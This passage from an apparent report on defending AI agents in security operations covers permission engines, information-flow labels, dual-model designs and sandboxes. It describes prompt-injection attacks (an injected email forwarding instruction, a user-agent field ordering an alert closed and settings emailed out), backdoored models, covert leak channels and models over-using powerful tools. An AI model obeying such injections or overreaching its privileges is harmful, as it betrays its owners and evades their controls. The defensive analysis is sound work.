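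3. A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares the old and new rules. The new ones would allow more calls, so they need approval.
4. The agent learns the user's Slack name, and the rule-writing model proposes allowing messages only to that name. This change only removes permissions, so it takes effect automatically.
5. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. The agent tries to obey, but no rule allows it to send email. The engine returns an error, and the agent goes on to post the summary.

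New rules P′ take effect without approval only when they allow no calls that the current rules P forbid, or A(P′) ⊆ A(P), where A(P) is the set of calls that P allows. An injected instruction may mislead the agent and the model that writes the rules, but it cannot add a permission unless the approver accepts the change.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle banking, travel, office work and Slack messages. Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB, another benchmark. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. A simpler defence that removed whole tools, rather than restricting their arguments, stopped fewer attacks and prevented more legitimate work.

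In these tests, the software approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The results therefore show how good the model-written rules were, but give little evidence of how much protection approval adds. When a person reviewed the first rules and every expansion, no AgentDojo attack succeeded. Only 6% of rule changes were expansions, so this review need not take long. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text in a tool's results can cause the update step to loosen the rules. Review matters because the solver detects this change, but someone still has to refuse it.

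Progent assumes that the user's request is harmless and that the attacker has not altered the model. Neither assumption is safe in a SOC with an unauditable model. The "request" may be an alert that contains an attacker's words, and a backdoored model could write loose rules from the start. An owner who distrusts the model should set an outer limit by writing fixed rules, which Progent does not let the model's rules override.

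*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) does not assume that the model is trustworthy. The agent starts without permissions and submits a list of its planned tool calls. MiniScope works out the smallest set of permissions the plan requires, asks the user to approve any new ones, and then gives the agent a temporary token. It forwards each call only if the permissions cover it, using the user's real credentials, which the agent never receives.

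Finding the smallest set of permissions takes some calculation because several permissions may allow the same operation, as happens with 24 of the 37 operations in Google Calendar. MiniScope gives each permission a weight based on how many operations it allows, then finds the combination with the lowest total weight that covers every call in the plan.

MiniScope's checks added 1–6% to the running time. Zhu and colleagues did not measure how many attacks MiniScope stops or how many tasks agents complete with it. They guarantee that no call runs outside the permissions the user granted, whatever the model does, but a harmful call within those permissions still goes through. The guarantee also depends on users reading what they approve. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope asked for confirmation on 18% to 60% of requests, depending on the user's habits.

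A policy engine protects only the calls that pass through it. One version of Progent works as a proxy, which is easy to install but cannot check calls to tools built into the agent. Surapani and colleagues note that a check in software close to the model can use information about the task but is easier to bypass, while a check inside the SIEM is hard to bypass but may be able to identify only the account that made the request. They recommend using both.

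### Fixed roles or permissions for each task?

A role is a set of permissions that an organisation approves in advance for one kind of work. An attacker can't change it by hiding instructions in a log, and an auditor can read it before the agent runs. The investigator role in Nakajima's tests prevented the exploit attacks in this way. But a role has to cover every task of its kind, so if an alert could require checking any employee's sign-ins, the role gives access to everyone's, even when the current alert concerns one person.

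Deriving permissions for each task can make them much narrower, but the task has to be translated into permissions, and language models do this unreliably. Zhu and colleagues gave five models the planned tool calls and a list of which permissions allow which operations, then asked for the smallest sufficient set. On tasks that used several applications, the models' choices allowed 1.12 (GPT-5) to 2.19 (Qwen3-30B) times as many operations as MiniScope's. The models also sometimes left out a permission the plan required. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites another study in which leading models made both kinds of error, so telling a model to be stricter would not be enough.

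A task may not have a single smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines tasks with several minimal permission sets, none of which contains another. For instance, one permission might give access to a day of mail in every mailbox, and another to the whole history of one mailbox. If either is enough for an investigation, the owner has to decide which is less dangerous.

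People also grant too much access. Zhu and colleagues found six cases in which ChatGPT or Claude requested more access to an outside service than its advertised functions needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connection allowed 50 operations but needed only 32. It could change and delete email, although the interface only offered to read it.

The more serious danger is a manipulated request. Surapani and colleagues warn that an altered prompt can lead the software to derive a broader permission than the user intended. For example, an intruder could type into a username field that the incident affects every mailbox in the finance department. A model that derives permissions from the alert's text might then grant access to all of those mailboxes, and the policy engine would correctly enforce permissions that the attacker had influenced.

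One precaution is to limit an agent's permissions before the model reads anything an attacker could have written. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) does this for coding agents by fixing the maximum permissions for the whole task before repository contents or tool results are available. In a SIEM, ordinary software could derive the permissions from the alert's type, its time and the affected machine's ID number, without using any free text.

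Owners can also combine the two approaches. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) recommends using a lasting role to limit an agent's overall access and, within that role, giving it only the tools for its current step. Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, adds a list of permission combinations that an agent must never hold. A manipulated request can widen the agent's access only as far as its role allows.

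### What models choose when they have a choice

An owner might instead give an agent several tools and rely on the model to pick the least powerful one that works. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested whether eleven models do this on 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with six tools, any of which could complete it; three had limited access and three had more than the task needed. To change a setting on a test system, for example, an agent could edit that system's settings or use an administrator's override.

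The limited tools returned a temporary error, such as a lost connection, on the first attempt and worked on the second. The powerful tools worked immediately. Yang and colleagues counted a task as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool within five turns while it still had a limited one left to try.

Six of the eleven models chose a powerful tool over a limited one in more than 30% of tasks. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B and 55.9% for Llama 3.1 8B, but below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Errors caused many of these choices. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in 5 tasks, after trying one limited tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Rates were among the highest for infrastructure tasks, which include security operations. An intruder who can overload a log service might therefore be able to push an agent towards its more powerful tools.

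The researchers then tried three remedies:

- **Prompting:** they told the models to prefer limited tools and to retry before using more powerful ones. This helped, but less so once the limited tools had failed.
- **General safety training:** an existing method made two models much less likely to carry out harmful requests. Over-privileged choices fell from 68.8% to 62.5% in one model and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other.
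- **Training on tool choice:** they trained models on examples of good choices, then used reinforcement learning to reward the use of limited tools. The rate for Qwen3-8B fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, with little change in its general abilities.

The last result may be optimistic, because the training tasks followed the same pattern as the test, in which an error is followed by success. The tools were also simulated, and errors were far more common than in most real systems, so the rates do not predict how often a deployed agent would overreach. But they show that it is risky to give an agent a powerful tool for emergencies and expect the model not to use it otherwise. An owner who withholds the tool doesn't have to rely on the model to avoid it.

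### Newer proposals: hidden tools and priced access

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, 2026) proposes hiding each high-risk tool until the task needs it and a trusted step has authorised its use. An agent replying to an email can search and write a draft, but the tool for sending appears only after the recipient has been confirmed. The software must also reject calls to hidden tools, because a model could guess a tool's name.

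One experiment compared a filter that hid risky tools with one that showed each tool when it was next useful, regardless of risk. Each of seven models faced 240 injection attempts. Every model made the attacker's high-risk call in 25% of them under the filter that ignored risk, and none did when risky tools were hidden. The models still completed all the tasks that required a high-risk action.

The rate was the same for all seven models because the simpler filter exposed a dangerous tool in exactly a quarter of the tasks, and the models called it every time. The experiment therefore tested the filters more than the models. Hiding tools is useful when a model cannot be audited, since even a backdoored model cannot call a hidden tool. But the protection fails if an attacker can forge the authorisation, for example if the text of an email can mark a recipient as confirmed. It also does not prevent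 misuse of a tool once the filter has exposed it.

In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) address the problem that narrow permissions lead to constant requests for more. They cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts, which suggests that approval often becomes a habit. In their scheme, an agent has a small baseline of access and can obtain more, up to a maximum that its owner sets. The extra access expires automatically, and holding it uses up a budget that refills over time.

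The cost depends on what the access allows. Reading might cost 1 unit, writing 3 and administration 9. The cost also rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination, such as reading untrusted text, reading sensitive data, and being able to change things or communicate externally. If the agent has a fraction φ of the combination, the software multiplies the cost by 1/(1 − φ). The multiplier is 1.5 when the agent has one of these three capabilities and 3 when it has two, and the software refuses the third. Each capability counts until the session ends, because the model still has whatever it has read. Under this rule, a triage agent that reads attackers' text and private logs could never obtain permission to close an alert.

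The model receives these costs and can choose a lower-cost way to do the task. A malicious model could ignore them, but separate software enforces the budget and the limits. Parkinson and colleagues report no experiments, so nobody knows yet whether models would respond sensibly to the costs.

### Whose account does the agent use?

These limits all apply to an account, and agents often use someone else's. In its July 2026 advice on agent permissions, Microsoft recommends giving each agent its own identity, with a named owner and a written purpose. If several agents share an account, the logs do not show which of them acted, and disabling the account stops them all.

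Anyone who copies a long-lived API key can use it until somebody revokes it, while a short-lived token soon expires. Surapani and colleagues suggest separating two kinds of credential. One proves which program is running and gives no access to data. The other permits a particular action, and the agent receives it only after software has checked the user, the rules and the proposed call. Even a short-lived token can outlast its task, so the software should cancel it when the task ends. Microsoft advises owners to practise disabling an agent and replacing its credentials. Such practice might have helped Cline's staff, who deleted the wrong token during an incident.

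When an analyst asks an agent for a log, the system has to decide whose rights apply. If it checks only the agent's rights, a junior analyst can use the agent to read files they could not open directly. If it checks only the analyst's rights, the agent gets all of a senior analyst's access, most of which is unrelated to the request. It is safer to allow only what both the analyst and the agent may do, and to record both names. The system that receives the request should repeat the check, as Microsoft recommends, instead of trusting the agent's software.

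A triage agent that starts automatically has no user whose rights could limit it, so its own account has to be narrow. This is a good reason not to attach the agent to an existing employee's account.

### When several agents' permissions combine

Permissions that look harmless separately can be dangerous together. An agent that can read a sensitive file and send email can leak the file, even if each permission passed its own review. The same can happen when the permissions belong to different agents. Suppose a triage agent can only write notes, and a response agent reads those notes and can isolate machines. An attacker who controls the triage agent may be able to get a machine isolated by writing a convincing note. In the attack on Sentry, a coding agent similarly acted on a false finding that Sentry's own agent had passed on.

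*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a way to check, before an agent is deployed, whether an attacker might use it to reach other agents' permissions. The owner draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write to something that the second reads. If two agents can exchange messages, arrows go both ways, because a reply can carry an injected instruction. The owner keeps only the arrows whose possible damage exceeds a chosen threshold. Following the remaining arrows from an agent shows which other agents' permissions an attacker might reach through it.

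The map shows which routes instructions could take between agents, but not whether an agent would follow them. It is still useful for checking designs that divide one powerful agent into several limited ones. *Bounded Agents* (2026) treats every agent in a chain of this kind as a point of attack. Dividing the agent achieves little if each of the smaller agents acts on the others' reports without checking them.

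### What official guidance asks for

Six government agencies, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), warn against giving agents broad access. Their guidance is not legally binding.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes least privilege in SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls. US federal agencies must apply such controls to their information systems, including any agents running on them. Private companies usually follow the catalogue by choice or because a contract requires it.

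The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit, included "excessive agency" in its 2025 list of the main risks in language-model applications. It recommends removing unnecessary tools and permissions, and having the receiving system authorise each request. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, the Model Context Protocol specification recommends starting with minimal scopes and requesting more when needed. Both sets of recommendations are voluntary.

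Microsoft's July advice is also voluntary, but more practical. Microsoft recommends separate roles for reading and writing, temporary access for unusual work, and extra approval before an agent deletes data, exports it or changes permissions. It also recommends that owners review an agent's permissions together as well as one by one. General advice like this leaves owners to set the exact limits.

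### An exact permission set for a triage assistant

A company might want a model to assess password-spray alerts. The limits below are illustrative, and a real owner would set limits based on past investigations.

When the SIEM raises an alert, ordinary software starts a task and records the alert's number, time and source address from fields that the company's own systems fill in. It then issues a token that expires after 15 minutes, or as soon as the assistant submits its assessment. The token allows four kinds of call.

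| Tool | Rows | Fields | Period | Limit per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read alert | The assigned alert | Type, time, source address, number of accounts tried | Current alert | 1 call |
| Search sign-ins | Sign-ins from that address, and all sign-ins to accounts it entered successfully | Event number, time, account number, address, country, result | From 24 hours before the alert until now | 10 calls of up to 200 rows |
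| Look up account | Accounts that the address entered successfully | Office, job type, whether the account has administrator rights | Current record | 20 accounts |
| Submit assessment | The assigned alert | "Likely malicious", "likely harmless" or "unclear", with up to 10 event numbers | Before the token expires | 1 call |

The assistant can handle 60 alerts an hour, and any others go straight to an analyst. It has no tools for closing alerts, reading email, changing rules, isolating machines, opening web pages or starting other agents. If an investigation leads to a laptop, an analyst can approve a separate permission to list the programs on that one machine for ten minutes.

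The model supplies only values, such as an account number. The policy engine builds the database query from them, adds the limits on rows and time, and removes any field that isn't permitted from the result. The engine also holds the SIEM credential, which allows it only to read these records and write assessments. The permitted fields exclude the username as typed and the browser description because an attacker could hide instructions in them.

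Suppose a backdoor makes the assistant request a year of the finance director's sign-in records. The tool is on the list, but the engine refuses and logs the call because the director's account is not connected with the alert and the period is too long. An uncompromised assistant would rarely make such a request, so the refusal is also a useful warning.

An attacker who fully controlled the assistant, choosing every call and verdict, could read up to 2,000 sign-in records for each alert, or 120,000 an hour at the maximum rate, as well as 1,200 account records. Setting off more alerts would not help much, because a new password spray would reveal the attacker's own attempts, plus records for accounts whose passwords the attacker already has.

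Those records would be hard to get out through the tools, because the assessment is the only output and it has no free text. An ordered list of ten event numbers chosen from 2,000 can encode about 110 bits (10 × log₂ 2,000), or roughly 14 bytes per alert, and only someone who can read the company's assessments could decode them. However, if an outside vendor runs the model, the vendor receives every record the assistant reads, and tool permissions cannot prevent that.

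The attacker could also label every real password spray "likely harmless" and cite only the events that support that verdict. The alerts would stay open, but the intruder would gain time if analysts left them until last. The attacker could instead mark false alarms as malicious and waste analysts' time on up to 60 of them an hour. The company could avoid the delay by ordering the queue without the assistant's verdicts, but the assistant would then save analysts much less work.

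## Can untrusted text be kept from steering the model's actions?

An assistant that sorts password-spray alerts can work without seeing the usernames that attackers type, so an instruction hidden in a username can't reach it. An agent that investigates phishing or attacks on a website has to read attackers' text, because that text is most of the evidence. Its owner has to keep the text from controlling what the agent does next.

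### Why a model has no boundary between instructions and data

Databases once had a similar problem. Many websites built commands in SQL, a database language, by pasting a visitor's input into a half-written command. A visitor could type a fragment of SQL into a search box and the database would run it, an attack called SQL injection. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the input separately, so the database treats the input as a value whatever it contains.

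A language model has no separate channels for instructions and data. Software joins the owner's instructions, the alert and the log entries into one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts the next token from all of them. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025 that developers may therefore never fix prompt injection as they fixed SQL injection. Developers can tag untrusted text as data, or train a model to give the owner's instructions priority. Both methods make an attack harder, but the underlying technology still doesn't distinguish instructions from data.

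David C describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy could fix the confused compiler by giving it a separate token for each file, but nobody has an equivalent fix for a model. David C advises owners to assume that an attacker may be able to use every tool the model has, and to choose another technology if they can't tolerate the remaining risk.

Training models to ignore every instruction they find in data would not help, because some of those instructions are useful. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to summarise a bug report, finds that the report depends on a second one, and summarises both. A tool's documentation also changes what an agent does. An attack differs from these cases in who wrote the text and how far the text changes the task. Web browsers have a similar problem with scripts from other sites and limit each script according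 to its source, but most agents don't record which source a sentence came from.

Adaptive attackers have easily bypassed detection filters and similar defences, according to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026). The designs below instead assume that some injected instructions will fool the model, and limit what can happen when they do.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

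An attacker can steal data through an agent that reads untrusted content, has access to private data and can communicate with the outside world. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named this combination and gave GitHub's MCP server as an example. The server let a model read public issues that anyone could write, access private repositories, and create public pull requests. Willison found that vendors usually fixed such flaws by blocking the route by which data could leave. Customers who combine tools from several vendors have to find those routes themselves.

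Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar idea into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, Meta requires supervision, such as a person approving the agent's actions. An email assistant with all three could obey a spam message's instruction to forward the inbox. Its owner could prevent this by letting it read mail only from trusted senders, keeping private mail away from it, or having a person check each message before it goes out.

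Meta's third property is broader than Willison's. An agent that can close alerts but can't send data outside lacks one part of the trifecta. It still has property C, because closing an alert changes the system's state.

A SOC agent's work tends to involve all three. It reads phishing emails and web requests that attackers wrote. It needs sign-in histories, employees' mail or the files on a laptop to find out what happened next. Its owner also wants it to save analysts time by closing false alarms or isolating machines. Even an agent that only investigates may look up suspicious addresses on the internet, and an injected instruction could make it request an address that contains a stolen password.

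Removing any one of these properties limits the agent. Without untrusted input, it can't examine the attack, and without private data, it can't tell whether the attack succeeded. If it can read everything but change nothing, it can only advise an analyst. This last option satisfies Meta's rule, but Meta says the rule isn't meant to prevent misinformation in an agent's response, and a false report is what an intruder wants from a triage agent.

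### Making the plan before reading the evidence

An ordinary agent chooses each step after reading the result of the last one, so hostile text in any result can change what it does next. In plan-then-execute, the model writes a full list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted data. Other software, which may include a second model, then carries out the list.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, illustrate this with a request to send today's schedule to the user's boss. The plan has two calls, one to read the calendar and one to email the result to the boss's address. A hostile calendar entry can't add a third call or change the recipient, but it can change the email's content.

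*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* describes an optional verifier, a person or a program, that checks the plan before anything runs. It also describes agents that write a new plan when a step fails. Replanning makes an agent more useful, but if the planning model reads the failed step's output, hostile text in it can influence the new plan.

An investigation fits this design badly, because each finding determines where to look next.

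### A model that reads but cannot act

The dual-LLM design, which Willison proposed in 2023, divides the work between two models. A privileged model plans the task and calls tools but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools.

The two models must exchange results without passing on an injected instruction. Ordinary software can handle the exchange by storing the quarantined model's answer under a name, such as VAR1. For example, to send a message to an address found in an email, the privileged model requests the address, receives only the name VAR1, and calls the sending tool with VAR1 as the recipient. The software then fills in the real address. Hiding the text from the privileged model doesn't make the call safe, because the attacker may still have chosen the address.

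*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) states that if the plan is fixed, an injection cannot add tool calls, but it can still cause a wrong answer, which the plan will then use. Data can also leak through a call already in the plan. In one example, the quarantined model copies private notes into a reply, which the plan then sends.

A simpler version gives each document to a separate quarantined model. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a search for invoices in which each model reads one file and returns only whether it is an invoice. A hostile file can cause its own misclassification but can't affect the result for another file. A SOC could process log entries this way, but detecting a password spray requires comparing entries, so ordinary software would have to count the failed logins.

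### How CaMeL tracks values

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, writes the plan as a computer program. The privileged model writes the program from the user's request, and a quarantined model turns untrusted text into values the program can use. CaMeL runs the program in its own interpreter, which records where each value came from and who may receive it. *ToolFence* (2026) describes how these records follow values from one tool call to the next. Before each call, the interpreter checks the records against a policy, so it can block an email that would send a private document to an address from a stranger's message. A plain dual-LLM agent might allow that email.

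Tracking has to cover which branches a program takes as well as the data it handles. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) identifies two gaps in CaMeL. Suppose a program must not reveal whether a bank balance is above some limit. It sets a marker to "rich" and changes it only if the balance is low. When the balance is high, the interpreter skips the line that would have labelled the marker as secret. The marker therefore stays public, and an email that depends on it reveals that the balance is above the limit.

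The second gap is in the ordinary software that restarts a failed program. Whether the policy blocked a run can reveal one bit of a secret, so an attacker who can cause repeated restarts could recover the whole secret one bit at a time. Both gaps come from details of CaMeL's implementation that an owner would be unlikely to notice. Garby and colleagues built an alternative whose tracking rules have a computer-checked proof.

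### How FIDES labels data

FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built at Microsoft, attaches two labels to each piece of data. One marks it as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists who may read it. If software combines two pieces, the result is untrusted when either piece was untrusted, and its permitted readers are the people on both lists. For a log that the SOC and the IT department may read and a personnel record that the SOC and HR may read:

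{SOC, IT} ∩ {SOC, HR} = {SOC}

A policy engine, which is ordinary software that limits an agent's tool calls, checks these labels before each call. It allows a consequential call, such as a payment, only if no untrusted data influenced the decision to make it. It allows a call that sends data out only if every recipient is permitted to read that data. Owners can apply either or both rules to a tool, and can decide whether a message's text must be trusted as well as its recipient.

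When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can pass the variable on unread, ask a quarantined model about it, or open it. Opening it marks the whole conversation as untrusted, which blocks most consequential tool calls from then on. Kolluri and colleagues explain that having these options makes FIDES more flexible than CaMeL, whose plan can't depend on what its tools return.

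FIDES can also limit the quarantined model's answer to yes or no. That answer carries at most one bit, which is too little to contain an instruction. An owner can therefore let the planning model make consequential calls even after it sees the answer.

### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the benchmark Shi and colleagues used to test Progent. AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacker's goals. The table shows the number of successful attacks and the share of tasks completed in separate runs without attacks. The basic agent has no variables, so anything untrusted it reads restricts the rest of its work.

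| Agent | Successful attacks | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policies | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with policies | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no policies | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with policies | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The policies stopped every attack, even on the basic agent. Hiding text in variables let the agent complete some tasks that the policies would otherwise have blocked, except in travel, where GPT-4o often used the variables badly. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

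The zeros depend on two choices Costa and colleagues made. They labelled a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so they knew in advance where the attacks would arrive. A SOC would have to find those fields itself, perhaps by sending marker words through its systems as AIOpsShield does. Costa and colleagues also excluded some results that AgentDojo had counted as successful attacks, including cases where hostile text changed the agent's wording but not its actions. Excluding those cases is reasonable for a travel assistant, but in a SOC such an attack could hide an intrusion.

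Reports differ on how much performance an agent loses under CaMeL. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the loss as comparatively modest, but when Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with GPT-5.2, it completed 66.7% without its policy checks and 37.5% with them. The choice of tasks probably explains much of the difference. Costa and colleagues classified 44% of the banking tasks as requiring the agent to read data before deciding what to do, compared with 5% of the office tasks. An alert investigation is much closer to the kind of task where the agent has to read data first. *ToolFence* also found CaMeL significantly slower than simpler defences, because the model has to write a whole program.

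Newer designs reduce task completion less. Garby and colleagues' own agent, RANDORI, completed 75% of the same banking tasks with its checks on, though with only 16 tasks, each run three times, that figure is uncertain by about 19 percentage points either way. RANDORI resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks across three models. Planning before reading untrusted text would have stopped about two-thirds of the attacks, because the user's task gave the agent no reason to make the calls the attacker needed.

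RANDORI gains some of this usefulness by letting the planning model endorse certain data, or mark it as trusted, before the agent reads it. Both successful attacks relied on endorsement. The user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without endorsement, RANDORI blocked the attack but also failed legitimate tasks of the same kind. One model's completion rate fell from 75% to 62.5%.

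Kolluri and colleagues built PRUDENTIA, an extension of FIDES that tells the planning model about the labels and policies so that it can avoid calls that need approval. With OpenAI's o4-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 73.2% of AgentDojo tasks and needed about 19 human approvals across them, while FIDES completed 75.7% and needed about 37. In tests on simulated websites, no attack succeeded against PRUDENTIA and it needed no approvals, but it only had to comment on a post or upvote it, which it could do without reading the post.

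Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a person would approve every legitimate action and stop every malicious one, which is unlikely where approval has become a habit.

CaMeL, FIDES and PRUDENTIA share Progent's assumption that the planning model is trustworthy. If that model had a backdoor, hiding log text from it would block a trigger in a log entry, but not a trigger such as the date. If the backdoor made the model choose a harmful tool call before it had read anything untrusted, FIDES would label the decision as trusted. The agent's tools therefore still need fixed limits, whatever the labels allow.

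### One suspicious web request

None of these benchmarks includes security triage, but the same design could handle an alert. Suppose an intruder sends a request to a company's website with a database command in the web address. In the user-agent field, the intruder writes that the security team has authorised the test, and adds instructions to close the alert, exclude the sender's address from future detection, and email the server's settings to an outside account.

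1. The SIEM raises an alert. Software labels the alert's type, its time and the server's ID number as trusted, because the company's own systems supplied them. It labels the web address and the user-agent field as untrusted.
2. The planning model sees only the trusted fields. Its plan is to fetch the request, have a quarantined model check it for a database command, and submit an assessment.
3. Software fetches the request and stores it in a variable. The planning model sees the variable's name.
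4. The quarantined model reads the request, including the false claim. It has no tools and may answer only "yes", "no" or "unclear". Suppose the claim fools it and it answers "no".
5. The policy allows this answer to select one of the assessments in the plan. The agent submits "likely harmless".

| Action | Can the intruder's text affect it? |
|---|---|
| Exclude an address from detection | No, the plan contains no such call |
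| Email the server's settings | No, and the quarantined model never receives them |
| Choose which records to read | No, the plan fixed this in advance |
| Assess the request | Yes |
| Decide how soon an analyst sees the alert | Yes, if the assessment sets the order of the queue |
| Close the alert | Yes, if the assessment can close it |

An undefended agent with the necessary tools might have carried out all three of the intruder's requests. Here the separation blocks two, even though the injection fooled the model that read it. Whether the third succeeds depends on what the owner lets the assessment do. A choice among three answers carries at most log₂ 3 bits, or about 1.6, but an intruder needs only one wrong answer to hide an attack.

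### When the untrusted text is the evidence

The verdict in this example can't be protected in the same way. Let V(t, c) be the verdict on a request with text t, where c is everything the agent knows from trusted sources. Complete separation would require

V(t, c) = V(t′, c)

for any two texts t and t′. The agent would then have to give the same verdict on an ordinary request as on one containing a database command, whenever the trusted fields matched. It would be immune to injection because it ignored the evidence.

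The owner wants the text to affect the verdict through what it reveals about the attack, not through what it asks for or falsely claims. Labels can't enforce this distinction because they record where the text came from, and the database command and the false claim came from the same sender in the same request. Only the quarantined model's judgement separates them, and attackers have often swayed such judgements in tests with log entries.

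Garby and colleagues found a similar limit with the altered payment file. The user wanted the agent to act on the file's contents, so no label could distinguish the right contents from the wrong ones. They report that developers of several other systems encountered similar cases, and suggest that the limit applies to the whole approach rather than to one design.

The owner then has to decide whether an untrusted answer may close an alert. FIDES's strict rule forbids this, so a person has to approve every closure. Endorsing the data first would not save much work, because an analyst who checks a request for false claims has already done most of the triage. A looser rule lets the agent close alerts, but it also lets an attacker close them by fooling the agent. A triage prompt in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) illustrates the risk by telling the model that a false-positive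 verdict closes the alert, possibly with no further human review.

That prompt also lets the model call an alert a false positive only if there is positive evidence that the activity is harmless, or if the alert shows no sign of an attack. This is a sensible standard as long as the sender's own text doesn't count as evidence. The company's schedule, for example, could confirm that the security team had planned a test of that server. Software can check the schedule without reading the request, and the intruder can't change the schedule by sending a request.

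Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss a comparable case in which a model ranks job applicants. If a separate quarantined model processes each résumé, hidden text can raise that applicant's score but can't lower anyone else's. They add that an applicant could get the same advantage by sending a résumé that looked better. Intruders could already disguise attacks, but usually only by changing the attack itself, which may make it slower or less likely to work. With prompt injection, they can instead put a sentence in a field the attack doesn't use, and the database command still runs unchanged.

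## What does a sandbox contain, and how do sandboxes fail?

A policy engine can check a tool call that closes an alert because the call specifies exactly what will happen. A call that runs a project's tests specifies much less, since the tests may start dozens of other programs, any of which can open files or connect to the internet without another tool call. Clinejection exploited this gap through a permitted command that installed a package, which then ran its own script.

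A sandbox is an environment that limits the files, processes and network a program can reach. The limits apply to every program started inside it, so the owner doesn't have to predict what a command will do. This matters most for agents that run commands, such as coding agents and forensic agents that open suspicious files.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides an agent's risk into the chance of a failure and the damage a failure could do. Better training has reduced the chance, but the possible damage grows as agents get more access. Anthropic now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would have refused to do a year earlier. A sandbox limits the damage an agent with such access can do.

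### Layers between the agent and the machine

The lightest sandboxes use controls built into the operating system. The kernel, the core of the operating system, handles every request to open a file or send data, so it can block requests from particular programs. Claude Code sets these limits with Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Commands can write only inside the project's folder and have no network access by default, according to InfoQ (2026). Any program a command starts inherits the same limits.

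Before Claude Code had a sandbox, it asked users to approve each write, shell command and network connection, and they approved nearly every request. Anthropic reports that the sandbox cut the number of requests by 84%, but that figure doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox stops.

OpenAI's Codex works similarly, and *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (Vaughan, 2026) describes two further protections. Codex can't write to the folders that hold the project's version history and Codex's own settings, so a misled agent can't loosen its own sandbox. Codex also rebuilds the list of environment variables before it runs a command, which keeps credentials in the developer's session from reaching that command.

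A container gives a program its own view of the machine's files and processes but usually shares the host's kernel. A flaw in that kernel may let a program escape to the host. Anthropic runs code for its Claude.ai chatbot in temporary containers with gVisor, which handles most of a program's requests itself instead of passing them to the host's kernel. These containers run on Anthropic's servers and have no access to the user's own files.

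A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker who breaks that kernel still has to break the software that runs the virtual machine. Small virtual machines start quickly enough that an owner can create one for each job and delete it afterwards. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic uses a full virtual machine for Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for general office work.

An owner needs to know which parts of an agent run inside these layers. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup*, an open-source project's guide to isolating Claude Code, warns that the sandbox covers the commands the agent runs but not its file-reading tool, which can still show the model any secret stored in the project. Microsoft extracted an API key from Claude Code through the same kind of gap.

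### Where data can go, and which credentials go with it

Many agents need some network access, for example to install packages. An egress allowlist limits that access to named destinations. In Claude Code, a proxy outside the sandbox relays each connection and prompts the user before allowing a new destination.

Anthropic's standard proxy checks the destination's name but doesn't decrypt the traffic, so it can't distinguish a harmless download from an upload of stolen files to the same site. Apache Magpie also warns that large delivery networks carry many websites, so a request that names an approved site may reach a different one. An owner can install a proxy that decrypts traffic, but that proxy can then read everything, including credentials. With Codex on macOS, the owner can only turn the network fully on or off, because Seatbelt can't filter by website.

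Data can leak even through an address that the vendor controls. Willison notes that Anthropic had missed a route through its own API, which customers use to reach Claude but which also accepts uploaded files.

Credentials need separate protection, since a program with a valid token can misuse any service it is able to reach. A credential broker is software outside the sandbox that uses a credential on the agent's behalf. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes one for Claude Code's web version, where the agent has to send code to GitHub:

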